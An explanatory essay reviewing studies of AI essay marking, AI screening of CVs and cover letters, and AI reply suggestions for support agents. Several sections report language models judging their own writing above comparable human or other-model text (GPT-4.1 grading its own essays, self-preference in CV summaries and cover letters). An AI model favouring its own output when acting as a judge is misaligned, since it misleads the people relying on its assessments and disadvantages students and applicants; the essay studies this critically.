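When AI essays get higher marks than ordinary student essays, markers may be rewarding quality rather than AI style. For example, AI essays usually contain fewer spelling mistakes, and correct spelling was a standard long before ChatGPT. Knowing which criteria the extra marks come from helps separate the two explanations.

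### What a total score hides

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) re-analysed scores for 30 Korean argumentative essays. Students wrote six of them, and four language models wrote the other 24 when told to write at an elementary, middle or high school level. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored every essay on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The AI essays averaged 71.79 points and the student essays 53.44.

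| Criterion | AI average minus student average |
|---|---|
| Spelling and other written norms | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | +2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | +2.06 |
| Seven other criteria together | +8.53 |
| Creative content | −3.06 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creative expression | −0.75 |
| Avoiding repeated words | −0.06 |
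| Total | +18.35 |

Spelling and register account for 45% of the gap. The readers gave AI essays the maximum for spelling in all 72 ratings, and for register in 70. The students' average was higher than every model's on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing, apart from one tie, but the totals don't show this.

Different weights would change the size of the AI essays' lead but probably wouldn't reverse it. The rubric gives half its points to expression, while the official Korean framework that the readers drew on gives it 10 out of 45. Even without spelling and register, the AI essays would lead by about 10 points, and they also led under the alternative weightings that Park and Han tried.

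The readers agreed well on the total scores, with a reliability of 0.82 for their averaged scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Reliability was 0.41 for creative content and only 0.23 for natural phrasing, so the students' lead on these criteria is uncertain. Low agreement also weakens the incentive to be creative, because a student can count on points for correct spelling but not for an original idea that the next marker may not value.

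The sample has only two student essays at each school level. The gap was 24.75 points at elementary level and 8.63 at high school level, so the average depends heavily on which pupils the AI essays are compared with. The readers had helped to write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from AI, and they guessed the source of each new essay as they scored it. Some criteria may therefore reflect differences they had already noticed between AI and student writing. The study illustrates well how a total score can mislead, but it can't show how Korean teachers mark.

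### When an AI marks AI essays

The gap can look even larger when the marker is also an AI. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) used essays from a 2024 trial of Estonia's digital school-leaving exam. Two people had graded each of the 764 essays by Year 12 students. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade the same essays with the official rubric and an instruction to be strict. They also had it write and grade 20 essays, and it gave 19 of them the maximum of 27 points and the other 26.

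| Average out of 27 | Human graders | GPT-4.1 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| 764 student essays | 13.95 | 18.2 |
| 20 essays by GPT-4.1 | Not reported | 26.95 |

GPT-4.1 gave the AI essays 26.95, 13 points more than the 13.95 that human graders gave the students' essays. About a third of that gap comes from the different grader, because GPT-4.1 scored the same student essays 4.25 points higher than the human graders did. The remaining 8.75 points are the difference between GPT-4.1's scores for the AI essays and the student essays.

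If GPT-4.1 marked its own essays as generously as the students', human graders would have given its essays about 22.7. It may have marked its own more generously, since models can show self-preference, a tendency to score their own output above comparable work. Finding out would require human graders to mark the AI essays.

GPT-4.1 and the students also wrote under different conditions. The model received the rubric rewritten as advice, and its essays all answered one question, while students chose from four. The students wrote under time pressure in a trial that didn't count, and some wrote only a few words. Karjus and colleagues take the result as a sign that the rubric describes qualities a model can reliably produce on request. They warn against treating the result as a direct comparison of machine and student ability.

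A teacher could easily repeat this set-up by accident. She might give a chatbot the rubric, ask it for a top-band essay, and then have the same chatbot mark the result. Full marks would look like confirmation that the essay is a good exemplar. But of the 764 student essays, one human grader gave full marks to seven and the other to two, and no essay got full marks from both. The AI exemplar could therefore set a standard that none of those essays had clearly reached, based on a mark from the model that wrote it.

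Some AI graders mark no more generously than people. On the Year 9 exam, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 3.66 points less than people on average, while OpenAI's o4-mini showed no overall difference from them. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found agreement ranging from 0.00 to 0.97 on a common measure, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI's marking on one exam is therefore a poor guide to its marking on another.

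### Low marks rise and high marks fall

In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, 125 students submitted the work for their degrees between 2022 and 2025. British universities mark out of 100 and group the marks into classes: 70 and above is a First, 60 to 69 an upper second, and 50 to 59 a lower second.

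| Mark from human markers | Average AI mark minus human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

When two assignments differed by 10 points in their human marks, their predicted AI marks differed by only 2.5 to 3.

Any second marker would produce some of this pattern. Human marks are partly luck, and an essay with a mark of 80 is more likely to have had a generous marker than a harsh one, so a fresh mark will tend to be lower. If two people's marks are equally spread out, the expected difference between two essays in the second person's marks is the difference in the first person's marks multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of marks. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between human markers, which would turn a 10-point difference into 4.7 to 9.3 points. The AI figure is well below that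 range. The AI marks were also less spread out, with standard deviations between 46% and 83% of the human ones, which luck in the human marks doesn't explain.

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found even stronger compression when they used two versions of ChatGPT to mark 50 first-year bioscience essays. The predicted AI mark was about 66 for an essay with a human mark of 50 and about 67 for one with a human mark of 80. The true compression is probably weaker, because only one person had marked each essay and the researchers used those marks to pick essays from across the range. The essays with extreme marks would therefore include some whose marks were too high or too low by chance.

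GPT-4o also rarely gave top marks in an older study by ETS, an American testing organisation. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that people gave 732 essays a perfect 6, while GPT-4o gave that score to three. This makes GPT-4.1's nearly perfect marks for its own essays in Estonia more striking, although the models, exams and instructions all differed.

The remedies researchers have tried have helped little. Corsi and colleagues told the models what share of students usually got each grade, which helped two of the three a little. Telling them explicitly not to bunch marks in the middle improved none of them. Giving them the university's full rubric didn't help, and it made Gemini less accurate. Averaging the three models' marks didn't fix the problem because the models made similar mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their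 errors had been independent. Kay and colleagues showed ChatGPT human marks, in one condition with the markers' feedback, and saw only modest and inconsistent gains.

They also found that marks were highest on average and most compressed when ChatGPT marked essays one after another in a single chat with only the rubric for guidance, which is how a busy teacher might well use it.

### What compression does to a student's incentives

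Suppose a human marker would give a student's essay 65, and six more hours of work on the argument would raise that to 75, moving her from an upper second to a First. Her predicted mark from the three AI models, on average, would rise by 2.7 points, from roughly 61 to 64, which is still an upper second.

She could instead spend one hour making her sentences more complex. In Corsi and colleagues' analysis, sentence complexity had no detectable relationship with human marks once they accounted for features such as length and vocabulary. For the AI marks, their figures imply a gain of about 0.9 points for an essay one standard deviation higher on this measure. If an hour's editing is enough for that, the choice looks like this:

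| Marker | Six hours on the argument | One hour on the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Human | +10 points, or 1.7 an hour | No gain |
| AI | +2.7 points, or 0.45 an hour | +0.9 points, or 0.9 an hour |

Under AI marking, an hour spent on the sentences earns twice as many points as an hour spent on the argument. The hours are hypothetical, and the gains come from comparing different essays, so they may not hold when one student revises her own. But compressing the range of marks can by itself make hard improvements less worthwhile, even if the AI never rewards anything it shouldn't. It also gives weaker students less to worry about, because an essay that a person would fail with a mark of 35 might get a mark in the fifties from an AI.

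Compression would matter less if a university graded students by rank, since 64 is still better than 61, but the AI marks put the essays in a somewhat different order from the human ones. A student with a better argument therefore couldn't count on a higher rank. When Corsi and colleagues stretched the AI marks back to the usual spread, they stretched the errors as well, and the average error grew.

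It is less clear that AI marking pushes students towards AI style in particular. Measurable features of the writing, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined AI marks but only 11.1% in human marks. Averaging three models removes some random variation, which explains part of the difference, but each model also showed the pattern by itself. AI essays tend to be dense and formal, so a marker that responds more to complex sentences may favour them. But the study didn't measure how closely any assignment resembled AI writing.

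AI markers don't simply reward length. In the British assignments, a combined measure of length and information density was the strongest predictor of both human and AI marks. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that models from the GPT and Llama families tended to give short or underdeveloped essays higher scores than people did. This fits AI markers' tendency to raise low marks, and it means students can't assume that padding an essay will earn a higher mark from an AI.

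### How people write for an AI judge

Students may respond to what they think an AI marker likes, whether or not they are right. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports a test of this from November 2024, in which 208 online workers in the US each wrote captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. The researchers told some workers, chosen at random, that a graduate student would judge their captions, and told the others that ChatGPT would. The criteria were the same for both groups (interesting, effortful and accurate), and a caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its image.

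People who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters compared with 229 in the other group, a difference of 0.278 standard deviations. They spent less time on each caption (85 seconds compared with 94) and pasted text into more of them (20.1% compared with 10.4%). Pasting is a rough sign of outside help, which may not have come from AI.

ChatGPT and the graduate students then graded all the captions on a nine-point scale. ChatGPT gave higher grades to the captions written for a human judge, averaging 6.32 against 6.05. The graduate students gave slightly higher grades to those written for ChatGPT, averaging 5.07 against 4.97, apparently because those captions were longer and more often contained pasted text, both of which the students rewarded. Among captions of the same length, both kinds of judge gave lower grades to those written for ChatGPT, by 12%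 to 21% of a standard deviation.

That last comparison is less reliable than the others. How much people wrote depended on which judge they expected, so captions of equal length may come from different sorts of writers in the two groups, even though the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. Greater use of tools doesn't explain the lower quality, since captions with pasted text tended to get better grades.

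The writers also seem to have misjudged what each judge rewarded. An extra 100 characters was associated with about one more point from the graduate students but only half a point from ChatGPT. If people wrote more for ChatGPT because they thought it gave more weight to length, they were wrong. Almog and colleagues suggest that people may have expected human judges to prefer concise captions. They also found that people enjoyed a high score from a human judge more than one from ChatGPT, so some may have cared less about impressing ChatGPT.

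Captions are very different from coursework, and nobody in the study received grades and adjusted their writing over a term. But the study does show that expecting an AI marker can change how people write before it has marked anything. A school that announces AI marking may therefore see longer and more hurried work because of what pupils believe about AI. Those beliefs could come from rumour or from the AI essays they have read.

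### When teachers see an AI mark first

Many proposals for AI marking keep a teacher in charge of the final mark. That protects students only if the teacher can disregard a bad suggestion, and anchoring may make this difficult.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each saw a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of its five answers were correct. The suggestion was too harsh in some cases, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in others, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI, and then asked for the teacher's own mark.

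When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if the suggestion supposedly came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it supposedly came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. For lenient suggestions, the label made no significant difference.

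The experiment measures only the effect of the AI label. No group marked the exercise without a suggested mark, so we can't tell from the size of the errors how strongly the suggestion itself pulled teachers towards 5. The reason for the label's effect is also unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to teachers seeing a harsh AI as competent, but they also report that teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones in both situations.

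If the result carries over to essays, the best students would lose the most from compression. AI markers give the best essays marks that are too low, and teachers were less willing to correct a low mark when it came from AI than when it came from a colleague. Weak essays would get marks that are too high, and teachers deferred to AI no more than to a colleague on those. Teachers might be even less willing to correct low marks on essays, which have no list of right and wrong answers, although a teacher who has read a whole essay may also have a firmer opinion of it.

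Having teachers mark before they see an AI's grade may help. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, studied essays that applicants to a teaching programme in Ghana submitted in 2023. Graders gave each answer a grade from 1 to 5, and for some applications then saw a grade from GPT-4. In more than 80% of cases where the two grades differed, the graders did not adopt GPT-4's, although some may have moved part of the way towards it. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), ten trainee and five experienced teachers in China also marked 50 essays before seeing an AI score and an explanation. Neither study can show what grades they would have given if they had seen the AI's first.

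Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) registered a trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, that may provide a more direct test. It compares teachers who mark without AI with teachers who have access to a trained or an untrained AI. It will measure the level and spread of their marks, so it could show whether AI support makes teachers' marks less spread out. The trial was due to finish in July 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

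### Do markers now expect more of human work?

If Sadler is right that markers adjust their expectations to the work they usually see, a steady supply of polished AI text should make ordinary student writing look worse to them. A clumsy essay written without AI that once would have earned a B might now get a C, though no study seems to have shown this effect.

The Ghana study comes closest to showing how graders reward writing that resembles AI's. Its detection software classified about 45% of the answers as AI-written, using a cut-off that had flagged none of the previous year's answers. These answers were about 40 words longer than the others, harder to read, and much less likely to contain details such as the applicant's university. Graders at first gave them clearly higher grades, but the gap halved as the graders read more applications and became more sceptical. The grading instructions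 did not mention penalising AI use.

These graders came to give less credit for a style they had learned to associate with AI. Their standards did change, but not in the way people worry about. An applicant who had picked up that style from AI exemplars but written every word herself could have lost marks too. The change may also partly reflect differences between early and late applicants. Late applicants used AI more, and if graders worked roughly in order of arrival, the answers they marked later may have differed in other ways.

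An exam board could test whether AI writing raises the standard for human work by taking student scripts from before ChatGPT, removing the marks, and mixing them into new batches. It would randomly assign some markers batches with many polished AI essays and others batches with none. If the same old scripts earned lower marks in the batches with AI essays, AI writing would have raised the standard.

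## How AI screening shapes job applications

Job applicants usually know less than students about how their writing will be judged. Few employers publish a rubric or explain a rejection, and an applicant may not know whether a person or a language model read her letter. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many organisations now screen CVs with general-purpose models that they haven't adapted to the task.

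AI screening could create a feedback loop. Applicants write with AI, employers screen with AI, and applicants and career advisers treat the applications that get through as good examples. The next applicants copy them, and the kind of application the screening model scores highly becomes the standard, even though no employer chose it.

Researchers have studied how applications are written and screened, but nobody seems to have tracked whether advice to applicants changes in response. It plausibly does, but the new advice may be wrong about what AI screeners reward, since even people who wrote captions for ChatGPT to judge seem to have misread what it rewarded.

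### Self-preference at equal quality

Self-preference may have inflated GPT-4.1's marks for its own essays, but it is hard to measure. When a model's own text is better than the alternative, choosing it is correct, so researchers have to compare texts of equal quality.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written CVs from before AI use became widespread. They removed the summary at the top of each CV and had several models write a new one from the rest of the document. Each model then chose the stronger of two summaries of the same candidate, its own and the human-written one, based only on the two texts.

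Self-preference is the share of pairs in which the model picks its own summary minus the share in which it picks the other one. A model that picks its own 90 times out of 100 has a self-preference of 80 percentage points. Xu and colleagues held quality constant by adjusting statistically for features such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the CV, and by having 18 people judge which summary in a pair was better.

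After the statistical adjustment, the five larger models had gaps of 67 to 82 points, which means they chose their own version about 84% to 91% of the time. The gaps are sometimes misreported as these percentages. The three models that Xu and colleagues checked against human judgements also tended to pick their own summaries when people thought the human-written one was better.

However, a model that favours its own text over a person's may favour any AI writing over human writing. The adjusted gaps were much smaller when the alternative came from another model. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over those of Meta's LLaMA 3.3, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. None of these gaps between models was statistically significant when human judgements were used to measure quality. Applicants who write their own CVs are at a disadvantage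 whether the model favours its own text or all AI text, but those choosing between two chatbots may gain little from guessing which one the employer uses.

Earlier methods may also have overstated how much AI judges prefer their own answers. A model that can't solve a problem may be unsure which of two answers is better, and so sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how often a judge voted for its own inferior answer with how often it voted for another model's equally inferior answer. On tasks such as mathematics, coding and summarising, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Some clear cases of self-preference remained, and this stricter test has not yet been applied to hiring.

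### From preference to shortlist

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates, and each candidate appeared twice, once with the human-written summary and once with a summary written by a model. The same model then picked four finalists. Without bias, it would pick two of each on average. The versions with AI summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting.

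No employer used these shortlists, and real applicant pools don't contain every candidate twice. A model can choose between two entries with identical experience only by their wording, which should matter less when candidates' experience differs.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced LLaMA 3.3's gap from 79 points to 30, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61. Taking a majority vote among the model and two much smaller ones worked better for GPT-4o, reducing its gap to 30.

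The vote may be less impressive than it looks, because adding two small models that chose at random would also halve any gap. They would outvote the large model only when both disagreed with it, which would happen a quarter of the time. GPT-4o's gap would fall from 82 to 41 with no improvement in judgement, and its preference for summaries that really were better would be halved too.

### When every letter comes from a model

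If most applicants use AI, how screeners treat different models' writing matters more. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, with 11 models as writers and nine of the same models as evaluators. For each of ten job adverts, they chose 50 real, anonymised CVs, half of which matched the advert more closely than the rest. Each writer model wrote one letter per candidate, for a total of 5,500.

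The evaluators gave scores from 1 to 10 and repeated each judgement four times. They made 414,000 evaluations: 18,000 of the CVs alone, 198,000 of the letters alone and 198,000 of the two together.

To compare writers, Pagan and colleagues calculated a preference gap for each pair of evaluator and writer:

gap(e, w) = average over all candidates of (score from e with w's letter − e's average score for that candidate across all 11 letters).

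If an evaluator gives a candidate 6.0 with Gemini's letter and an average of 5.5 across all the letters, that candidate contributes +0.5 to Gemini's gap. Both figures come from the same evaluator rating the same candidate, so the candidate's qualifications and the evaluator's general strictness cancel out.

When evaluators saw only the letters, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the largest average gap, +0.45, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, had the lowest, −0.53. When evaluators also saw the CV, the largest average gap fell to +0.12. For comparison, the better-matched candidates scored 2.25 points higher than the others on their CVs alone. The models' ranking also changed. GPT-4o-mini fell from +0.44 to −0.05, so an applicant who chose it because it did well on letters alone would have gained nothing.

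Some evaluators still favoured their own letters when they had the CV, but the other evaluators often liked the same letters.

| Model | Gap it gave its own letters | Average gap from all evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.22 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.19 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.14 | +0.12 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash favored its own letters barely more than the average evaluator did, whereas DeepSeek V4 Flash favored its own about twice as much as average. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no self-preference, with a gap of −0.001. Even this may slightly favor its own letters, because other models chose them in only 47% of comparisons.

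### How many candidates lose a place

Pagan and colleagues then tested whether a letter could move a weaker candidate above a stronger one. For each job, they ranked the 50 candidates by the evaluator's score for the CV alone. They gave the top 25 candidates letters from one writer and the other 25 letters from another, and counted how many candidates fell out of the top 25.

In the worst pairing, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the stronger candidates' letters and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the weaker candidates' letters. Because of this mismatch, an average of 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places, in addition to the roughly two who lost them even when the same model wrote everyone's letter.

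This is close to an upper limit for the average effect, since it assumes that every strong candidate uses the weakest writer. Pagan and colleagues treat small local models as the option for people who can't pay, but many such applicants would probably use a free commercial chatbot instead. "Qualified" also overstates how strong the 25 were, since their CVs scored only about 4 out of 10 on average. None of the candidates had applied for the job.

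The study includes no human-written letters, so it can't show how someone who writes her own would fare. Pagan and colleagues expect her to face a larger disadvantage, but they base this on other research, including the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

AI evaluators can also change their choices based on presentation when no particular writer is involved. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) changed the wording, structure and polish of CVs but kept the evidence of competence the same. These changes reversed 29.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's choices between candidates and 41.4% of Mistral-7B's. Both are small models, and larger ones may be more consistent.

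### What the evaluators rewarded

Pagan and colleagues measured features of each letter, such as length, readability and emotional tone, to explain the ranking of writers. When the evaluators saw only letters, they rewarded similarity to the job advert most, nearly three times as much as readability, which came second. They all penalised letters with more paragraphs and a neutral tone. They also rewarded both readability and long words, which almost no writer combined.

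GPT-4o-mini's letters stayed closest to the adverts, which helps explain their success without the CV. This closeness is not only a matter of style, because a candidate who suits a job gives any writer more to say that matches the advert.

The measured features explained almost as much of the variation in scores as the writer's identity did. Pagan and colleagues conclude that evaluators react to recognisable writing habits rather than a hidden signature. That seems likely, but about 20 features may be enough to tell 11 writers apart. If so, the features would explain about as much of the variation as identity does, regardless of what evaluators react to. Rewriting letters to change one feature at a time would be a better test.

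### What a tailored letter tells an employer

Writing a cover letter that closely matches a job advert used to take some work. Economists call such a letter a signal. Employers can learn about applicants from it because writing it takes effort, and good candidates find that effort easier or more worthwhile. If a chatbot can write one in seconds, the letter may still look good, but employers may learn little from it about the applicant.

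Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied job applications on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to mid-2024. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they were tailored to the job.

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
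| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Spread of scores (standard deviation) | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Value to employers of a proposal one standard deviation more tailored | $25.67 | $14.85 |

The last row means that, before ChatGPT, better tailoring raised a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by about $26. (The scores and values for the later period come from jobs posted after March 2024.)

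After ChatGPT, proposals' scores became more spread out instead of all reaching the same polished level, but the differences were less informative to employers. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal usually wrote a more tailored one, and those who wrote tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted a good result. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

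The best-known figure from this research, a 19% drop in how often employers hire the most able fifth of workers, comes from a simulation, though Pagan and colleagues cite it as an observed effect. Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and then removed proposals as a source of information. In the simulation, employers also hired the least able fifth 14% more often. In the real market, proposals had lost only about two-fifths of their dollar value as a signal, so the actual effect could well be smaller.

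Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site's launch of its AI writing tool in April 2023. They measured tailoring by shared keywords and found that its link with callbacks, meaning private messages from employers, fell by 52%. It fell by 36% even for letters written without the tool. Those workers may have used ChatGPT instead, but some probably tailored their own letters and got less credit for it because employers couldn't tell their work from AI writing.

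Employers relied more on workers' records on the site, which are harder to fake but put newcomers at a disadvantage. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion over the following months. These results don't rule out a change in who gets hired, but they show no sign of a large loss to employers.

Human employers on Freelancer.com gave less weight to how well a letter was tailored to the advert once AI had made tailoring easy. The AI evaluators in Pagan and colleagues' study still rewarded similarity to the advert more than any other feature of a letter. The studies differ in many ways, but a firm that replaces its human readers with a model may start rewarding tailoring that those readers had learned to discount.

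### Whether AI help gets people hired

Better writing can still help an individual applicant. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, in which writing help raised the chance of being hired by 8%. The help came from older software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar.

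Generative AI seems to have helped applicants less with cover letters. In two field experiments, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues found that it improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. This resembles the Ghanaian graders' growing scepticism and would work against the loop wherever people still read the letters and can tell which ones AI wrote.

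### When employers write with AI too

A model may also have written the job adverts that applicants tailor their letters to. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment in which another online labour market randomly offered some new employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. Those employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but they made no more hires than the others. The harm to jobseekers, including lost time, was six times as large as the employers' time savings.

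*More, but Worse* (2024), an earlier version of Wiles and Horton's paper, describes an experiment with 181,962 employers in June and July 2023. Three-quarters of those offered a draft job post accepted it. The resulting posts were more alike than posts by employers who weren't offered one.

According to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, applicants also used to take a long, detailed post as a sign that the employer was serious, but the AI drafts were all about equally long, and they were vaguer. An employer might have asked for a programmer with four years' experience who knew Python and Julia, but the AI draft might ask for an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering. An applicant can write a letter that closely matches the second post without showing that they know either language.

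## How AI suggestions define good practice at work

Job applicants have to guess what a screening model scores highly, but many employees can see an AI system's standard for good work in the customer replies or lines of code it drafts for them. These drafts serve as exemplars, even though nobody calls them that, and workers can often use them with a single click. Researchers have studied the effects in some detail in customer support and software development.

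### Learning from the best agents' chats

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small firms. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions in chats that last about 40 minutes on average. The best agents have habits that are hard to put in a manual, such as asking more questions before they offer a fix. Managers coached each agent weekly but had little time, and often only pointed out a weak metric, such as a long average chat time.

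The developer of the company's AI tool trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, further on a large set of support chats. The chats were labeled by outcome, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long that took, and chats by top performers counted for more. The model learned which replies tended to go with good outcomes, including phrases like "Happy to help you get this fixed asap". During a chat, the tool shows the agent suggested replies and links to technical documents. A new agent sees roughly what a successful colleague might say, and can send, edit or ignore it.

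Customer service chats are a firmer basis for an exemplar than a teacher's request for a "superior" essay, because the agent either solved a real customer's problem or didn't. But the outcome doesn't show which parts of a good chat mattered. A cheerful phrase may be associated with good outcomes only because good agents happen to use it.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare agents who had the tool with those who didn't yet, using data on 5,172 agents. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour, a gain of 0.30 on a base of about two. The weakest fifth gained 36%, while the strongest fifth showed no clear change. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. Managers chose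 who got access first, which could bias the result, but a statistical check for this gave a larger effect.

A gain like this can also lead the employer to expect more. Managers told the researchers that companies commonly adjust performance targets when too many agents meet them. If that happens, an agent who works without the suggestions will have to meet a target that reflects the performance of agents who use them.

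### What agents kept when the tool failed

The tool sometimes crashed, which allowed a rough test of how agents performed without it. During these outages, agents who had been using it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. They were hardly faster if the outage came after one month with the tool, but clearly faster after three. Only agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed the improvement.

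This fits the cover-letter experiment, but the evidence is weaker. During outages, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long chats lasted, not whether agents solved the problems. Outages were rare, and customers may have had different problems at those times. The gains during outages also look larger than the 10% to 15% seen while the tool was working, which learning alone wouldn't explain. The most cautious reading is that agents didn't become helpless without the tool and may have learned something from it.

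### How alike their messages became

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the texts of strong and weak agents. It was 0.55 among agents without the tool and 0.61 among those with it. An agent's own chats from different months had a similarity of only 0.67, because customers and topics change. If 0.67 is a practical ceiling, the tool closed half the gap. Weaker agents' messages changed more than stronger agents' did, so the increase probably came mostly from weaker agents writing more like stronger ones.

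Agents followed 38% of the tool's suggestions on average, so some of the rise comes from the tool's own wording. Messages written during outages could show how much, but the outage analysis covers only speed.

The researchers also had Google's Gemini score how closely each agent's messages resembled those of a native speaker of American English. Scores rose with the tool, and more so in the Philippines than in the US. The paper's example of non-native usage is that Filipino agents often wish customers a "blessed day". The phrase is correct English but an unusual way to end a business chat in the US. American customers may well prefer the more familiar style. But as with the Indian writers whose texts moved towards American ones, a measure like this counts a local habit as a shortcoming.

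### Whether the strongest agents lose

Among the strongest fifth of agents in the American company, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly. This could partly be because some agents had ranked that high through luck that didn't last. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this pattern in agents' productivity and found no strong sign of it. They also found small losses in quality among agents with more than a year's experience, which is better evidence of a real decline because grouping agents by experience doesn't select those who have just been lucky.

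*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and properly randomised experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. It ran for four weeks in early 2024 and included 5,940 support agents who had been in the job for less than a year. About half got an assistant that used Alibaba's Qwen language models to draft a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. The agents often handled several chats at once, and customers could rate them from one to five afterwards.

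With access to the assistant, agents took 8% less time to identify the problem, and whole chats were 1% shorter. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points, but the share who came back with the same problem within three days stayed at about 38%. Agents didn't fix more problems, which makes sense because the rules on what they could offer hadn't changed. A manager who looked only at ratings would conclude that the AI-drafted opening was better practice, even though customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem.

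Dividing the agents into fifths by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment makes the results look much more dramatic. The table covers agents with access to the assistant, and its last column gives Ni and colleagues' estimate of the effect of access.

| Agents by earlier rating | Chats in which they used AI | Rating before | Rating during | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.81 |
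| Second fifth | 25% | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | 22% | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | 18% | 3.64 | 3.67 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | 18% | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.28 |

Weaker agents used the suggestions more and seem to have gained a great deal, while the strongest seem to have lost, though both effects are probably exaggerated.

Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so luck affects an agent's four-week average, and some of the gap between the fifths would have closed even without the assistant. Agents who got the assistant should therefore be compared with agents from the same fifth who didn't. The listed regression adjustments cover each agent's usual level and each day, but not how each fifth would have changed anyway. The estimated effects are also fairly close to the simple before-and-after changes. In the lowest fifth, for instance, the estimate is +0.81 and the simple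 change is +0.80.

The size of the loss is another reason for doubt. The top agents used the assistant in only 18% of their chats. For their overall average to fall by 0.28, the assistant would have had to lower their scores by about 1.5 points in each of those chats, which is a large effect for a tool that drafts the opening lines.

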